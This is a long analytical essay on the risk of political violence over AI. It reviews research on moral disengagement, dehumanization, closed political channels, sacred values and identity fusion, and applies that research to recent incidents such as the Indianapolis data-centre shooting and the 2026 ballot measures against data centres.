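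People on both sides of the argument about AI treat their opponents as enemies. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks AI will probably kill everyone. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, he describes supporters of faster AI development who call anyone who delays it a murderer, because AI could cure diseases. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, said that an investor had called for violence against him.

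### Conscience as a brake or a motive

Most people feel bad when they do something cruel, and expecting to feel that way often holds them back. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people avoid this self-condemnation. They may tell themselves that the harm serves a noble purpose, describe it in mild words or compare it with something worse. They may put the responsibility on an authority or spread it across a group. They may also ignore the consequences, blame the victim, or see the victim as less than human.

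Some phrases that Mowshowitz asks other worried people to stop using closely match Bandura's list. Saying that the AI companies "brought this on themselves" blames the victims. Calling violence the "inevitable result" of a failure to stop the companies leaves out the attacker's choice.

Moral disengagement can also help people build something they think is dangerous. An engineer who fears that AI will kill everyone may keep working on it, reasoning that a competitor would do the same work anyway, which spreads the responsibility across the industry. The engineer may be right about the competitor, even if the argument also eases their conscience.

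In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that people usually hurt others because they feel that morality permits or even requires it. A man who avenges his wife's murder, or brothers who kill a sister for supposedly dishonouring the family, may believe it would be wrong to hold back. Bandura describes conscience as a restraint that people learn to disable, whereas Fiske and Rai think it often motivates the violence.

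Much of the evidence for this view is what perpetrators say about themselves, and someone who acted out of greed or temper has good reason to call it justice. Sometimes both accounts fit, as with Aum Shinrikyo, whose teaching that murder helped the victim could have eased a member's conscience or given him a sense of duty.

The two accounts make different predictions about dehumanization, or seeing people as less than fully human. If conscience restrains violence, dehumanizing victims should make any kind of violence easier. But if the attacker wants to punish the victim, dehumanization should make little difference, because only someone with a human mind can deserve punishment and understand it.

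### Does dehumanization increase violence?

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) ran five online experiments with Americans to test whether dehumanizing victims increases violence, reported in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*. They measured whether participants thought a victim could plan, feel pain, and experience love and anger. They called violence instrumental when the attacker harms someone as a means to something else, and moral when the attacker thinks the victim deserves it.

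In the first experiment, which had 187 participants, people who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of sweatshop goods and animal testing (a correlation of .39). But how much of a mind they saw in murderers and enemy soldiers was unrelated to their support for execution or killing in war (.01). A second experiment, with 101 participants, was about drone strikes. People who saw Iraqi civilians as less human approved more of strikes that killed them (.34), but there was no reliable relationship for strikes on terrorists.

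In the third experiment, 363 people imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some were told they would get $2 million for it, and others that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. Half of each group read that the stranger was John, a 29-year-old who was ambitious and imaginative but insecure, and the other half read only that he was "a man". On a seven-point scale, willingness to do it for money averaged 4.64 for the anonymous man and 3.90 for John, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Willingness to do it as punishment hardly differed, averaging 4.04 for the anonymous man and 4.13 for John.

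The last two experiments tested the reverse, whether imagining violence changes how people see the victim. Participants who imagined pricking a stranger's finger for $10 rated him as less human than those who imagined no harm (3.91 against 4.46 on a five-point scale). Participants who imagined doing it to punish an evil stranger did not rate him as less human. When the evil stranger was asleep, imagining the punishment made people rate him as more human (3.60 against 2.98).

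The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Rai and colleagues needed a reliable difference between the two effects to show that dehumanization matters more for one kind of violence than for the other. In the thumb experiment, the only experiment that varied how human the victim seemed, that difference missed the usual standard of significance (p = .086) and accounted for less than 1% of the variation in people's answers. John's description also made him a particular individual, which may make people less willing to harm him for reasons that have little to do with whether he seems to have a mind.

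In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) retested one result from the paper with 855 people. FORRT's database of replications lists this as a success in its entry *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*. The original result came from 182 people, about half the participants in the thumb experiment, so the replication probably covered only the offer of money. If so, the more surprising finding, that dehumanization makes no difference to punishment, still needs its own replication.

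### The reply from defenders of the older view

Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, defend the idea that dehumanization promotes violence of both kinds. They study people who openly say that a group is less than human, often by placing it on a picture of evolution from ape-like ancestor to modern human. Across studies covering 128,022 people, they found a correlation of .35 between such dehumanization and support for violence, compared with .16 for dislike. Dislike barely predicted support for violence once they accounted for dehumanization.

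Most of those studies had measured dislike only as cold feelings, so hatred might have explained the result. Landry and colleagues therefore surveyed another 3,773 people, including Russians and Ukrainians, Israelis and Palestinians, and Hindus and Muslims in India, and measured hatred, disgust and judgments of immorality as well. Dehumanization still predicted support for violence in every sample, though only weakly among Hindus. It also predicted support for violence when Americans rated terrorists and paedophiles, whom many people think deserve punishment. This is the best evidence against the claim that dehumanization is irrelevant to moral violence.

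Some critics reply that calling people animals is only an insult. Landry and colleagues asked 1,180 participants who had given a group a low rating what they had meant, and 59% said they really thought its members were less than human. But someone might believe this and also see the victims as people. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith argues that people doubt dehumanization because they expect beliefs to be consistent, when much of mental life is not.

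The causal evidence is more limited. Bandura and his colleagues found in 1975 that people were more aggressive towards a group they had heard described as a "rotten, animalistic bunch". As Landry and colleagues point out, that description would also make people dislike the group. In their own experiment, with 753 Americans, some participants read and watched accounts of Russian soldiers who had disobeyed orders or felt remorse about invading Ukraine. These participants dehumanized Russian soldiers less (by 0.48 standard deviations), supported war crimes against them less (by 0.40), and disliked them less. A statistical analysis suggested that the drop in dehumanization mattered more than the drop in dislike, but it could not prove which change came first.

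Another possibility is that how severely people want to punish someone depends mainly on how bad they think that person's character is. Brennan, Enock and Over (2024), in *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*, reached that conclusion from six studies of how people would punish criminals.

Part of the dispute is about definitions, because a person can accept that an enemy thinks and suffers and still call him subhuman. Outrage and dehumanization also tend to rise together. Bastian, Denson and Haslam (2013), in *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, found correlations of about .2 to .4 between them in judgments of offenders. In *‘It’s not just immoral!’* (2025), observers rated wrongdoers as less human the more their behaviour harmed others. If that pattern extends to imagined harms,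 observers would rate people blamed for human extinction as very low in humanness.

Except for Bandura's, these experiments measured attitudes or imagined acts. *Dehumanization and mass violence*, a study of Nazi propaganda, notes that little evidence connects dehumanization with actual mass killing. Rai and colleagues suggest that Nazi comparisons of Jews to rats may mainly have reduced the German public's sympathy for the victims, and that the officials who persecuted Jews had other reasons for their hatred.

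### Whom does writing about AI blame?

Some people who fear AI blame named individuals. Mowshowitz asks them to stop calling people at AI companies "evil", "mass murderer" or "child murderer", even if they think the words are accurate. He says only a few people talk like this and nearly all the prominent people worried about extinction firmly condemn violence. The words he objects to describe guilty human beings rather than animals, so someone looking for danger in this kind of writing should pay more attention to accusations of deliberate murder than to comparisons with vermin.

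Many writers on AI risk blame competition instead. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, treats the race between companies and between countries as a danger in itself, since a careful developer may fall behind a reckless one. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), a favourite essay among people who worry about AI, the blogger Scott Alexander names such races after the demon Moloch, who stands for situations in which everyone ends up worse off although nobody wanted that.

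Other writers present the AI system itself as the threat. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that "if humans are no longer the most-fit species, we may go away", which makes extinction sound like a natural process. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a claim about what would happen no matter who built the system. Mowshowitz defends such claims as "cause and effect" and distinguishes them from calling everyone who tries to build the technology a mass murderer.

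The distinction is sound, but a single inference can lead a reader to drop it. If a reader believes that building superintelligence will kill everyone, a man trying to build it may look like a murderer, even if the writer never calls him one. Mowshowitz quotes several opponents of the movement who say that anyone who really believed the forecast would use violence, and who call worried people cowards or frauds for refusing. Soares answers that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones". The taunts are illogical, and they are also reckless because a frightened person might be persuaded by them.

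### Executives who share the fear

Platformer collected statements in which the industry's leaders sound much like their critics. Elon Musk said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon". Altman compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project and imagined its scientists asking "what have we done?" In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that "humanity needs to wake up".

These statements should make it harder to see the executives as monsters, because they show people who understand the danger and care about it. Remorse softened Americans' views of Russian soldiers. Personal ties should also make it harder to hate a whole company. Many people who worry about AI work with, fund or are friends with people at the companies they criticize, and Platformer's columnist discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic.

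But because of the same statements, the executives can't claim they didn't know. A chief executive who had never heard of the danger would be careless at worst, but one who described it in 2015 and kept building looks like the racing driver. The Russian soldiers in the experiment had refused orders or said they regretted taking part, whereas the executives are still building AI. They usually answer that someone less careful would otherwise build it first. A reader who rejects that answer will see them as people who knowingly put everyone's lives at risk and who, as Platformer points out, also lobbied against laws to restrain them.

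Which effect is stronger probably depends on how close a person is to the field. Colleagues and friends hear the executives' reasons and can argue with them. Someone who knows an executive only from alarming quotations sees an apparent confession but has no such personal contact. According to Mowshowitz, the man accused of attacking Altman's home had posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a campaign group, but had no formal role in the group. That fits the explanation, though one alleged attacker is very little evidence.

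### From blame to a target

Someone who blames a system may still attack the people in it. Ted Kaczynski's manifesto condemned industrial society, but he sent his bombs to individuals. An attacker can't physically strike at something abstract like competition, so he has to choose someone or something to represent it. Famous executives are easy to choose, and the man accused of attacking Altman's home allegedly carried a list of names.

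A believer might also attack someone without thinking that person guilty. Rai and colleagues count violence as instrumental even when its purpose is "a greater moral good", so killing an innocent engineer to delay AI would qualify, as would harming a receptionist who happened to be in the building. If their results hold, seeing these people as less than human would make such violence easier, though it might matter less in an attack on a hated executive.

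People with these motives need different answers. Killing one person would be very unlikely to stop AI, because a company can replace an executive and its researchers can move to a rival. That is a good reply to someone who sees the victim as an obstacle, but it may not persuade someone who wants to punish, because punishment can seem worthwhile even when it prevents nothing. That person would need to doubt that the executive deserves to be harmed, or accept that only a court may punish.

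## Do closed political channels push people towards violence?

Someone who blames AI executives for a coming catastrophe can vote, sue, protest or campaign for a law to stop them. According to one long-standing theory of terrorism, people turn to violence when they see no lawful way to be heard. If this is right, the risk of violence over AI depends partly on how governments respond to public concern.

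### Crenshaw's account of causes

The classic version of the theory comes from the political scientist Martha Crenshaw. Her paper *The Causes of Terrorism* (1981) separates conditions that merely make terrorism possible from those that give people a reason for it. Russia's new railways, for example, let revolutionaries of the 1870s travel to their targets but did not give them a motive. She names two conditions that do supply a reason. One is a concrete grievance shared by an identifiable group, such as an ethnic minority that faces discrimination from the majority. The other is a lack of opportunity to take part in politics. Crenshaw thinks terrorism is doubly likely where a government blocks legal opposition but is too inefficient to suppress illegal opposition, as in tsarist Russia.

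Crenshaw also warns against assuming that "where there is terrorism there is oppression". Most of the terrorist groups active in Western Europe and Japan in the 1970s could have campaigned legally. They chose violence because they found legal methods too slow, distrusted the government, or could not win over a majority. She cites a ranking of 87 countries by number of terrorist campaigns between 1961 and 1970, in which the United States came first.

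Crenshaw suggests that terrorism may be most likely where the general public is passive and a small elite is dissatisfied. This sounds uncomfortably like the politics of AI, where many voters say they are worried but do little about it, and a small, well-educated minority is deeply alarmed. But the same description fits the early stages of many peaceful movements, including the campaign against the slave trade.

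Crenshaw uses her historical cases to illustrate the theory, not to test it, and nearly all of them involve violence. She mentions two leaders who chose peaceful resistance, Mohandas Gandhi and Martin Luther King, even though Gandhi's followers lived under colonial rule and local officials kept many of King's from voting. The theory is also about organizations, which deliberate and compete for support, so it may not apply to someone acting alone.

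The sociologist Donatella della Porta, who studied left-wing militants in Italy and Germany, puts more weight on change over time. She uses the term "political opportunities" for the features of a political system that affect whether protest is likely to succeed, such as how open its institutions are and whether protesters have powerful allies. Their effect depends on how activists perceive them. Della Porta and the political scientist Sidney Tarrow examined newspaper reports of Italian protests between 1966 and 1973, and found that the most serious violence came as mass protest was declining. Italy was a democracy throughout and the militants still had the right to protest, but most of the people who used to protest with them had stopped.

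### Comparing countries

Dictatorships don't suffer the most terrorism, as we would expect if closed political channels were its main cause. In a 2006 paper, the economist Alberto Abadie compared ratings of terrorism risk for 186 countries and found that countries with an intermediate level of political freedom had higher risk than both the freest and the most authoritarian. One explanation is that harsh dictatorships crush their opponents before they can organize, while free countries give opponents peaceful ways to seek change.

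Different features of democracy may also have opposite effects on terrorism. The political scientist Quan Li studied international terrorist attacks in about 119 countries from 1975 to 1997. Countries with more democratic participation had fewer attacks, as the theory predicts. But countries whose institutions placed more limits on the government had more attacks, perhaps because those limits also protect people who are planning violence.

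The best support for the theory comes from research on ethnic exclusion. Seung-Whan Choi and James Piazza examined 130 countries from 1981 to 2005 and found more domestic terrorism where governments shut some ethnic groups out of power. Members of an excluded minority have a much stronger case for saying they lack options than people who fear AI, because they can't change their ethnicity and winning an argument would not get them into government. People who fear AI have the same political rights as everyone else and need to persuade more of their fellow citizens.

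All these comparisons rely on records of terrorism that are probably more complete for democracies, where reporters can write about attacks freely. The comparisons also describe countries rather than people. A country that excludes a minority may have more terrorism even if the attackers come from another group.

### Closed, or only believed to be closed?

"Politics has failed" can mean several things. The law may forbid someone to vote or protest. A government may allow both but ignore the results. A campaign may be making progress too slowly for people who expect disaster soon, or it may be losing. Aum Shinrikyo, for instance, was free to run in an election and lost.

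Only the first two of these are closed channels, but people who are losing may feel as shut out as people who can't vote. Crenshaw accepts that terrorists often believe they had no choice, but adds that "their perceptions may be flawed". *Political Explanations* (Crenshaw, 2005), a later summary of an expert group's conclusions, also treats perceptions as part of the explanation, alongside opportunities and resources.

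Focusing on whether attackers believe political channels are closed makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. A researcher can check whether a country holds elections, but usually learns what an attacker thought of them only from statements made after the attack. An attacker might well say "I had no choice" whether or not that was the reason.

In the study by Jamie Bartlett and his colleagues, nonviolent Muslim radicals distrusted their governments, as the terrorists did, but were more likely than the terrorists to have joined political protests. Protest may have given them an outlet, or people who already rejected violence may have been more willing to protest. Either way, some people who distrust a government still think pressuring it is worthwhile.

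### Veilleux-Lepage's framework

In 2026 Yannick Veilleux-Lepage of the Royal Military College of Canada applied these ideas to AI. He asked whether AI is creating the conditions that have led to political violence in the past. Other researchers had mostly asked how terrorists might use AI.

He divides grievances about AI into three domains. The first is the economic order, which covers lost jobs, wealth concentrated in a few companies, and the burden of data centres on nearby towns. The second is state and institutional power, which includes governments that fail to regulate AI and governments that use it for surveillance or war. The third, which he calls the social and personal fabric, covers loneliness, the loss of a working identity, and direct injuries such as a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The domains often overlap. A translator replaced by software may lose her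 income and her working identity, and feel abandoned by the government.

Another idea that connects the domains is the accountability gap, in which no identifiable person made a harmful decision. Suppose an algorithm rejects someone's claim for benefits. Its designers had never heard of the claimant, and the official who sends the letter didn't make the decision. Veilleux-Lepage argues that people in this position still look for somebody to blame, and may settle on whoever is most visible.

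AI is changing faster than retraining schemes, courts and regulators, which take years to adapt. People harmed in the meantime may conclude that they have no lawful remedy, and Veilleux-Lepage thinks this conclusion precedes violence more consistently than any other factor.

He treats fear of extinction separately from grievances such as losing a job because the harm has not happened yet. In his account, the motive for violence therefore depends entirely on two beliefs: that the threat is real, and that lawful ways of stopping it are closed. Neither belief is enough alone. For example, a person can be certain that AI threatens to kill everyone and still expect a treaty to prevent it.

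The accountability gap does not fit fear of AI well. The people building advanced AI are easy to identify, because they run famous companies and have described the danger themselves. Veilleux-Lepage notes that people who warn about AI often name those responsible and say that governments are failing to control them. But he adds that attackers have to conclude for themselves that nothing lawful can work and that the task therefore falls to them.

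Veilleux-Lepage built the framework from historical comparisons and early news reports, mostly from North America, Britain and Western Europe. He has not tested it on a representative set of cases and doesn't claim that it predicts attacks. He also acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people have some such grievance about AI, but fewer than a handful of alleged attackers have acted on one. He argues that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient.

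That is a reasonable answer, but it leaves the framework with little predictive power. To refute a claim that grievance is necessary, a researcher would need to find an attacker without one, and the categories are so broad that almost any attacker would have one.

Veilleux-Lepage's main historical example is the Luddites, English textile workers who in 1811 began destroying the machines that threatened their livelihoods. He suggests that such violence faded once reforms and welfare arrived, though he grants that historians disagree. But the government had also made machine-breaking a capital crime, sent in troops and hanged some of the offenders, so repression may have done as much as reform to end the violence.

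In *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, Abrams (2026) uses the framework to argue that governments should answer public concern about technology instead of treating it mainly as a security threat. Abrams says anti-technology violence is accelerating, but cites only three recent incidents. One is an alleged plot against a White House event. The plot's only link to AI is that a suspect had been in touch with a group whose many complaints included data centres' water use.

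### The shooting in Indianapolis

One of the other two incidents is the shooting at the Indianapolis councilman's home. On 1 April 2026 Ron Gibson spoke at a public meeting in favour of a data centre in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighbourhood in his district. The crowd booed him, and most of the room stood in opposition. The city's development commission approved the project anyway. Early on 6 April someone fired 13 shots at Gibson's front door while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep, and left the "No Data Centers" note on the doorstep. Neither was hurt. According to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*, a neighbourhood group that opposed the project condemned the violence the same day and denied any involvement.

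Mirror Indy (2026) reported in early May that residents worried the data centre would bring noise and use too much water and power. Their complaints had nothing to do with extinction. Old industries, including lead smelting, had contaminated the neighbourhood's soil, and people had spent years trying to clean it up. Police had arrested nobody when the report appeared. Without a known attacker, the motive is a guess based on a three-word note.

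Even if the note is sincere, it is weak evidence about people who fear AI catastrophe. The neighbours would have had the same complaints about a data centre that had nothing to do with AI. Moving it to another county would have solved their problem, but would not reassure someone who thinks advanced AI will kill everyone wherever the computers are. A few people may oppose data centres for both reasons, but nothing reported about the shooting suggests this attacker was one of them.

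The case is more useful as evidence about political channels, though that evidence is mixed. The full council had not yet voted when the shots were fired, so opponents still had a lawful chance to stop the project, but a poor one. Another councilman, Jesse Brown, later tried to force a public hearing and failed, because only the member for the affected district, Gibson, could request one, and Gibson supported the project. The council approved the project on 4 May.

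Opponents won a broader victory in August, when the council voted 23 to 1 to pause new data centres until the end of 2027, as Mirror Indy reported. The development commission gave final approval nine days later. The pause did not apply to three projects the city had already approved, including the one in Martindale-Brightwood. By July, at least 17 Indiana counties had temporary bans on data centres and two had permanent ones, according to WFYI (2026).

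The shooting seems to have achieved nothing for the cause. The project it apparently targeted went ahead, and in the most direct response, councillors voted to remove their home addresses from public disclosure forms, as Axios' *No more delays for Indy's data center rules* (2026) reported. Nobody can rule out that fear influenced some later votes, but the large, organized local opposition is enough to explain the pause.

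### The votes of November 2026

Voters elsewhere were even more successful. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November to restrict the building of data centres (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, and that 77% of voters sided against data centres.

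In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, had already gone further by banning data centres, by 10,321 votes to 1,362, and only another public vote can lift the ban (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). The issue also helped candidates for higher office. In Texas, the winners of the races for governor and senator had both called for limits on data centres or an end to their tax breaks (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

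These results are strong evidence that voting can work for people who object to a local data centre, but much weaker evidence that it can work for people who fear extinction. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists the voters' concerns as energy bills, land use, local control and the economic effects of AI. A town that blocks a data centre can't stop the company from training the same AI system somewhere else. Only national governments, probably acting together, could do that.

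### Congress, the states and the courts

At the national level, the response has been slower and less clear. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI rules on his first day back in office, but by June 2026 he had signed an order that Abrams describes as a turn towards regulation. A bipartisan bill was also before the House of Representatives, and fourteen states were considering a pause on new data centres.

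Lawful pressure can bring partial success, as it did in California. In 2024 the state's governor vetoed a bill that would have required safety measures for the most powerful AI models. A year later he signed a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Supporters of the first bill could see the narrower law as a start or as a defeat, and someone who expects catastrophe within two years is more likely to see it as a defeat.

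Courts are less useful to people who fear extinction. A parent who believes a chatbot contributed to a child's death can sue the company that made it, and several have. But federal courts generally require a plaintiff to show an injury that has already happened or is about to happen. A plaintiff relying on a forecast that AI may kill everyone in ten years would have great difficulty meeting that test, even if the forecast were well supported.

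The technology industry has far more money than its critics. Abrams reports that some of the largest companies spent a combined $50 million on federal lobbying over nine months, and that their spending has nearly doubled since 2020. They have also paid for election campaigns. Understandably, only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, and only 15% trust AI companies to make decisions about it.

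The AI industry's lobbying doesn't always work. In 2025 parts of the industry backed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump later ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the states' victory was incomplete. Events like these give people grounds to call the political fight over AI regulation unfair, but not to say that its outcome is already decided.

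Lack of voter support may be a bigger obstacle than money. Few voters rank AI among their most important issues, so politicians have little reason to take risks over it. A movement in this position can still use political channels, try to build support by lawful means, and protest. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home knew of at least one lawful group, because he had posted on PauseAI's chat server.

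### If AI is inevitable, is violence pointless too?

Some people who fear AI agree, in despair, with the executives that if one company stopped, another would build advanced AI anyway. Anyone who accepts this may stop voting or protesting because they think neither can change the outcome.

The argument that AI is inevitable counts just as much against violence as against new laws, because rival companies and governments that would carry on after a law would also carry on after an attack. Someone who really thinks AI is inevitable has no practical reason to hurt anybody, and may simply give up. It is more dangerous to believe that one violent person can stop AI when laws and protests can't.

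People who hold that belief often have no idea how the violence would produce the result they want. Crenshaw's example is Narodnaya Volya, the Russian revolutionary group that wanted political freedoms and thought killing the tsar would force his successor to grant them. Its leaders never worked out in detail why this would happen. The group killed Alexander II in 1881, and his son responded with harsher repression.

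## Do certainty, sacred values and group loyalty make people willing to fight?

The members of Narodnaya Volya risked execution for a plan they had never worked out. The anthropologist Scott Atran thinks the most committed fighters often act without weighing what they could lose against what they are likely to gain. He calls them "devoted actors", people who hold a value they will not trade away and feel inseparable from a group that shares it.

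### Values that people refuse to sell

A sacred value is one that a person refuses to trade for money or other material benefit. It need not be religious. Atran (2025) notes in *What Sustains Wars* that the presumption of innocence can be a sacred value.

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people treat sacred values differently from strong preferences. It surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or a smaller Islamist ally. Everyone opposed the compromises on offer, but only some, the absolutists, ruled them out no matter how much their people might gain. 46% of the settlers were absolutists about giving up land, and more than 80% of the refugees were absolutists about their right to return to homes in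 Israel.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a peace deal. In one basic version for settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank to a Palestinian state. In the second version, the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years. The third offered no money, but Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

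Money made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence, but had the opposite effect on other participants. The symbolic concession instead cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by three-quarters, compared with the basic deal. A similar concession by Israel roughly halved the odds that absolutist refugees would feel joy at news of a suicide attack. These concessions did not seem to make anyone more confident that the deal would bring peace.

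Atran later put similar offers to Hamas leaders. Mousa Abu Marzouk, then the group's deputy chairman, became angry when Atran added American aid to a deal. "We do not sell ourselves for any amount," he said. But he thought an Israeli apology would be important "as a beginning".

The deals in the experiments were hypothetical. For some of the results on violence, participants predicted how many of their own people would support it, rather than saying what they would do themselves.

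Some psychologists call such values "pseudo-sacred" because people in laboratory studies will compromise on them for a good enough reason, such as saving many lives. Atran replies that real fighters have abandoned their families and died for theirs. Both observations can be true, because a person may refuse every bribe and still compromise for another moral reason. The absolutists did roughly this when the other side made a sacrifice too.

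### Feeling at one with a group

Researchers usually measure identity fusion, the feeling of oneness with a group, using a small circle for "me" and a large one for the group. In one version, people choose from pictures in which the circles overlap by different amounts, and only those who choose the most complete overlap count as fused. In another, people drag the small circle across a screen.

Gómez and Atran (2017), in *The devoted actor's will to fight*, used this measure on the front line in northern Iraq. In early 2016 their team interviewed 56 people who had fought the Islamic State at the village of Kudilah: 19 soldiers of the Kurdish regional government, 17 Kurds in the Iraqi army and 20 Sunni Arab militiamen. The team asked the fighters which of five things they would do for a sacred value: die, let their family suffer, kill civilians, carry out a suicide attack, or torture women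 and children. On average, the regional government's soldiers were willing to do 2.6 of the five, and the other two groups fewer than two.

The fighters also had to choose between their values and their groups, and 59% chose a value over their own family at least once. These fighters accepted more of the five acts. When the team gave 545 people in Spain a similar choice, more than 77% of those choosing between a value and their family chose the family. Spaniards who put the value first were also more willing to make sacrifices for it, such as losing a job or going to prison, but the choice explained only about 4% of the variation in willingness to make such sacrifices.

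In another task, fighters adjusted the size of a figure on a screen to show each side's physical strength and, separately, its "spiritual" strength, meaning conviction. Those who thought their own side had more conviction than the Islamic State were willing to sacrifice more. Differences in perceived physical strength had no reliable effect, which supports Atran's view that these fighters were not simply calculating their chances.

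But all 56 fighters in the front-line study held sacred values and felt fused with at least one group. With nobody who lacked either trait for comparison, the study can't show that either one makes people willing to fight. To make that comparison, Gómez and Atran relied on online studies in Spain, which had 6,649 participants altogether. In one study of 816 people, those who felt fused with Spain, held democracy sacred, and had just read a reminder of the 2004 Madrid train bombings were the most willing to make sacrifices, though even they were, on average, more unwilling than willing.

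*Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* (Martel, Buhrmester, Gómez and colleagues, 2021) casts doubt on the idea that the two traits are especially powerful together. In its six studies on gun rights and abortion, fusion with a cause predicted willingness to fight and die for it better than sacred values or moral conviction did, and the traits did not strengthen one another's effects. In the first study, of 291 Americans, the three together explained about 19% of the variation in willingness.

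The wording of the questions may partly explain why fusion ranked first. Someone who agrees with the statement "I am one with my position on gun control" may also agree with other dramatic statements, including one about dying for that position.

### Soldiers, first responders and campaigners

Many people who are no danger to the public score highly on these measures. *Extreme overvalued beliefs and identities* points out that most people are fused with their families and would risk their lives for them, and that soldiers are often strongly fused with one another. In 2025 Atran's team surveyed 613 people in Taiwan who would have to respond to an invasion, including reservists, first responders and transport workers. The team classed 49% as devoted actors because they felt fused with Taiwan and held democracy sacred.

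Lawful campaigners also score highly on fusion. *The Radicalization of Brexit Activists* reports that more than 70% of the British demonstrators it studied were fused with their campaign group. The fused demonstrators were more willing than the others to say they would fight or die for the group, but the questions were hypothetical.

Studies of people who have been violent should be more informative. *Willingness to sacrifice among convicted Islamist terrorists versus violent gang members* compared jihadists, gang members and other prisoners in Spain. The jihadists said they would sacrifice more for their religion than the others said they would for the values they cherished most. They were also the only prisoners who said they would sacrifice more for their value than for their group. But the interviews took place on average more than four years after sentencing, so some of this devotion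 may have developed in prison.

Gómez and Atran tried to check whether fighters' stated willingness to sacrifice matched their actions by asking who had been wounded. More than half of the 56 fighters had been, and they expressed more willingness to sacrifice than the rest. Being wounded shows that a fighter took real risks, but it also depends on luck and may itself deepen commitment. All these fighters were already at war, so the studies provide little evidence about what would lead a civilian to start using violence.

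*Extreme overvalued beliefs and identities* describes fusion as one of several factors. Research on violent extremists' writings found that extreme violence was associated with fusion combined with a perceived threat to the group's existence, hostility towards outsiders, and group norms that condone violence. This would help explain why the paramedic and the suicide bomber can get the same score for fusion.

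### The quest for significance

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski starts from a wish that nearly everyone has, to matter and to have other people's respect. His "3N" model says that three things together push people towards violent extremism, which *Radicalization Leading to Violence* sets out:

- need, the desire for personal significance
- narrative, a story in which violence against some enemy is the way to gain it
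- network, the people who endorse that story and reward violence with status

A man who feels humiliated after losing his job might recover his self-respect through a new career or by falling in love. *Means substitutability in personal significance restoration* found that people see both as ways to regain significance. According to the model, he is likely to choose violence only if he also has a story in which violence is the right response and companions who would admire him for it.

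Most people want several things at once, and these wants restrain one another. Someone who wants to be a hero usually also wants to stay out of prison and see their children. Kruglanski and his colleagues argue in *On the psychology of extremism* that extremism begins when one need "crowds out" the others, which removes those restraints. In *To the Fringe and Back*, Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues add that extreme behaviour is rare because few people can keep up such an imbalance.

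Single-mindedness does not have to lead to violence. *Living on the Edge* (Moskalenko and Kruglanski, 2025) finds the same psychological pattern in Mohandas Gandhi, Osama bin Laden and Steve Jobs, the founder of Apple. Gandhi and bin Laden both gave up comfort and relationships for one cause. Because the theory covers all three men, it explains devotion better than violence, and it has to rely mostly on the narrative to tell them apart.

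*Significance Quest* (Da Silva, Trottier and colleagues, 2024) combined 42 studies and found that violent extremism was strongly related to the quest for significance, moderately to narrative and network, and weakly to need. *Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism* (Wood and Hales, 2024) pooled samples totalling 30,082 people to examine a wider range of needs, such as belonging and self-esteem, and found no significant overall relationship with extremism. But people who said they strongly desired these things were somewhat more extreme (a correlation of .21), while people whose needs were already satisfied were only very slightly less so (-.09).

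How badly someone wants to matter seems to predict extremism better than how much respect they lack, but the results depend heavily on the questions asked. *The significance quest theory and the 3N model*, a review of 84 studies, found that researchers measured every part of the model in very different ways.

### Wanting certainty, and seeing no meaning

Psychologists call the desire to replace doubt with a definite answer the "need for closure." Moskalenko and Kruglanski describe 2018 research on captured Islamic militants in the Philippines and Tamil separatists in Sri Lanka. Those who had felt more humiliated or marginalized had a stronger need for closure, and both were related to more extreme political views. In experiments with Americans, remembering a humiliation increased people's need for closure and made their political views more extreme. The researchers changed how humiliated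 people felt but only measured their need for closure, so they could not prove that wanting certainty made the views more extreme.

Wanting certainty is also different from having it. Someone who hates doubt might seize on either the claim that AI will certainly kill everyone or the claim that it is certainly harmless.

*Is a meaningless world easier to destroy?* (Snook, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports seven studies of people's most general beliefs about the world. The 2,245 participants included activists for several causes, prisoners and members of the American public. Only one belief was consistently related to intentions to use violence across four ideological groups in the United States. Participants who thought that most things, including people, matter and have meaning were less inclined to use violence.

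In Kazakhstan, imprisoned jihadist terrorists were less likely than murderers, rapists and other violent offenders in the same prisons to see the world as meaningful. This comparison is better than most because both groups were violent offenders living in similar conditions, but it can't show what the terrorists believed before they joined a violent movement.

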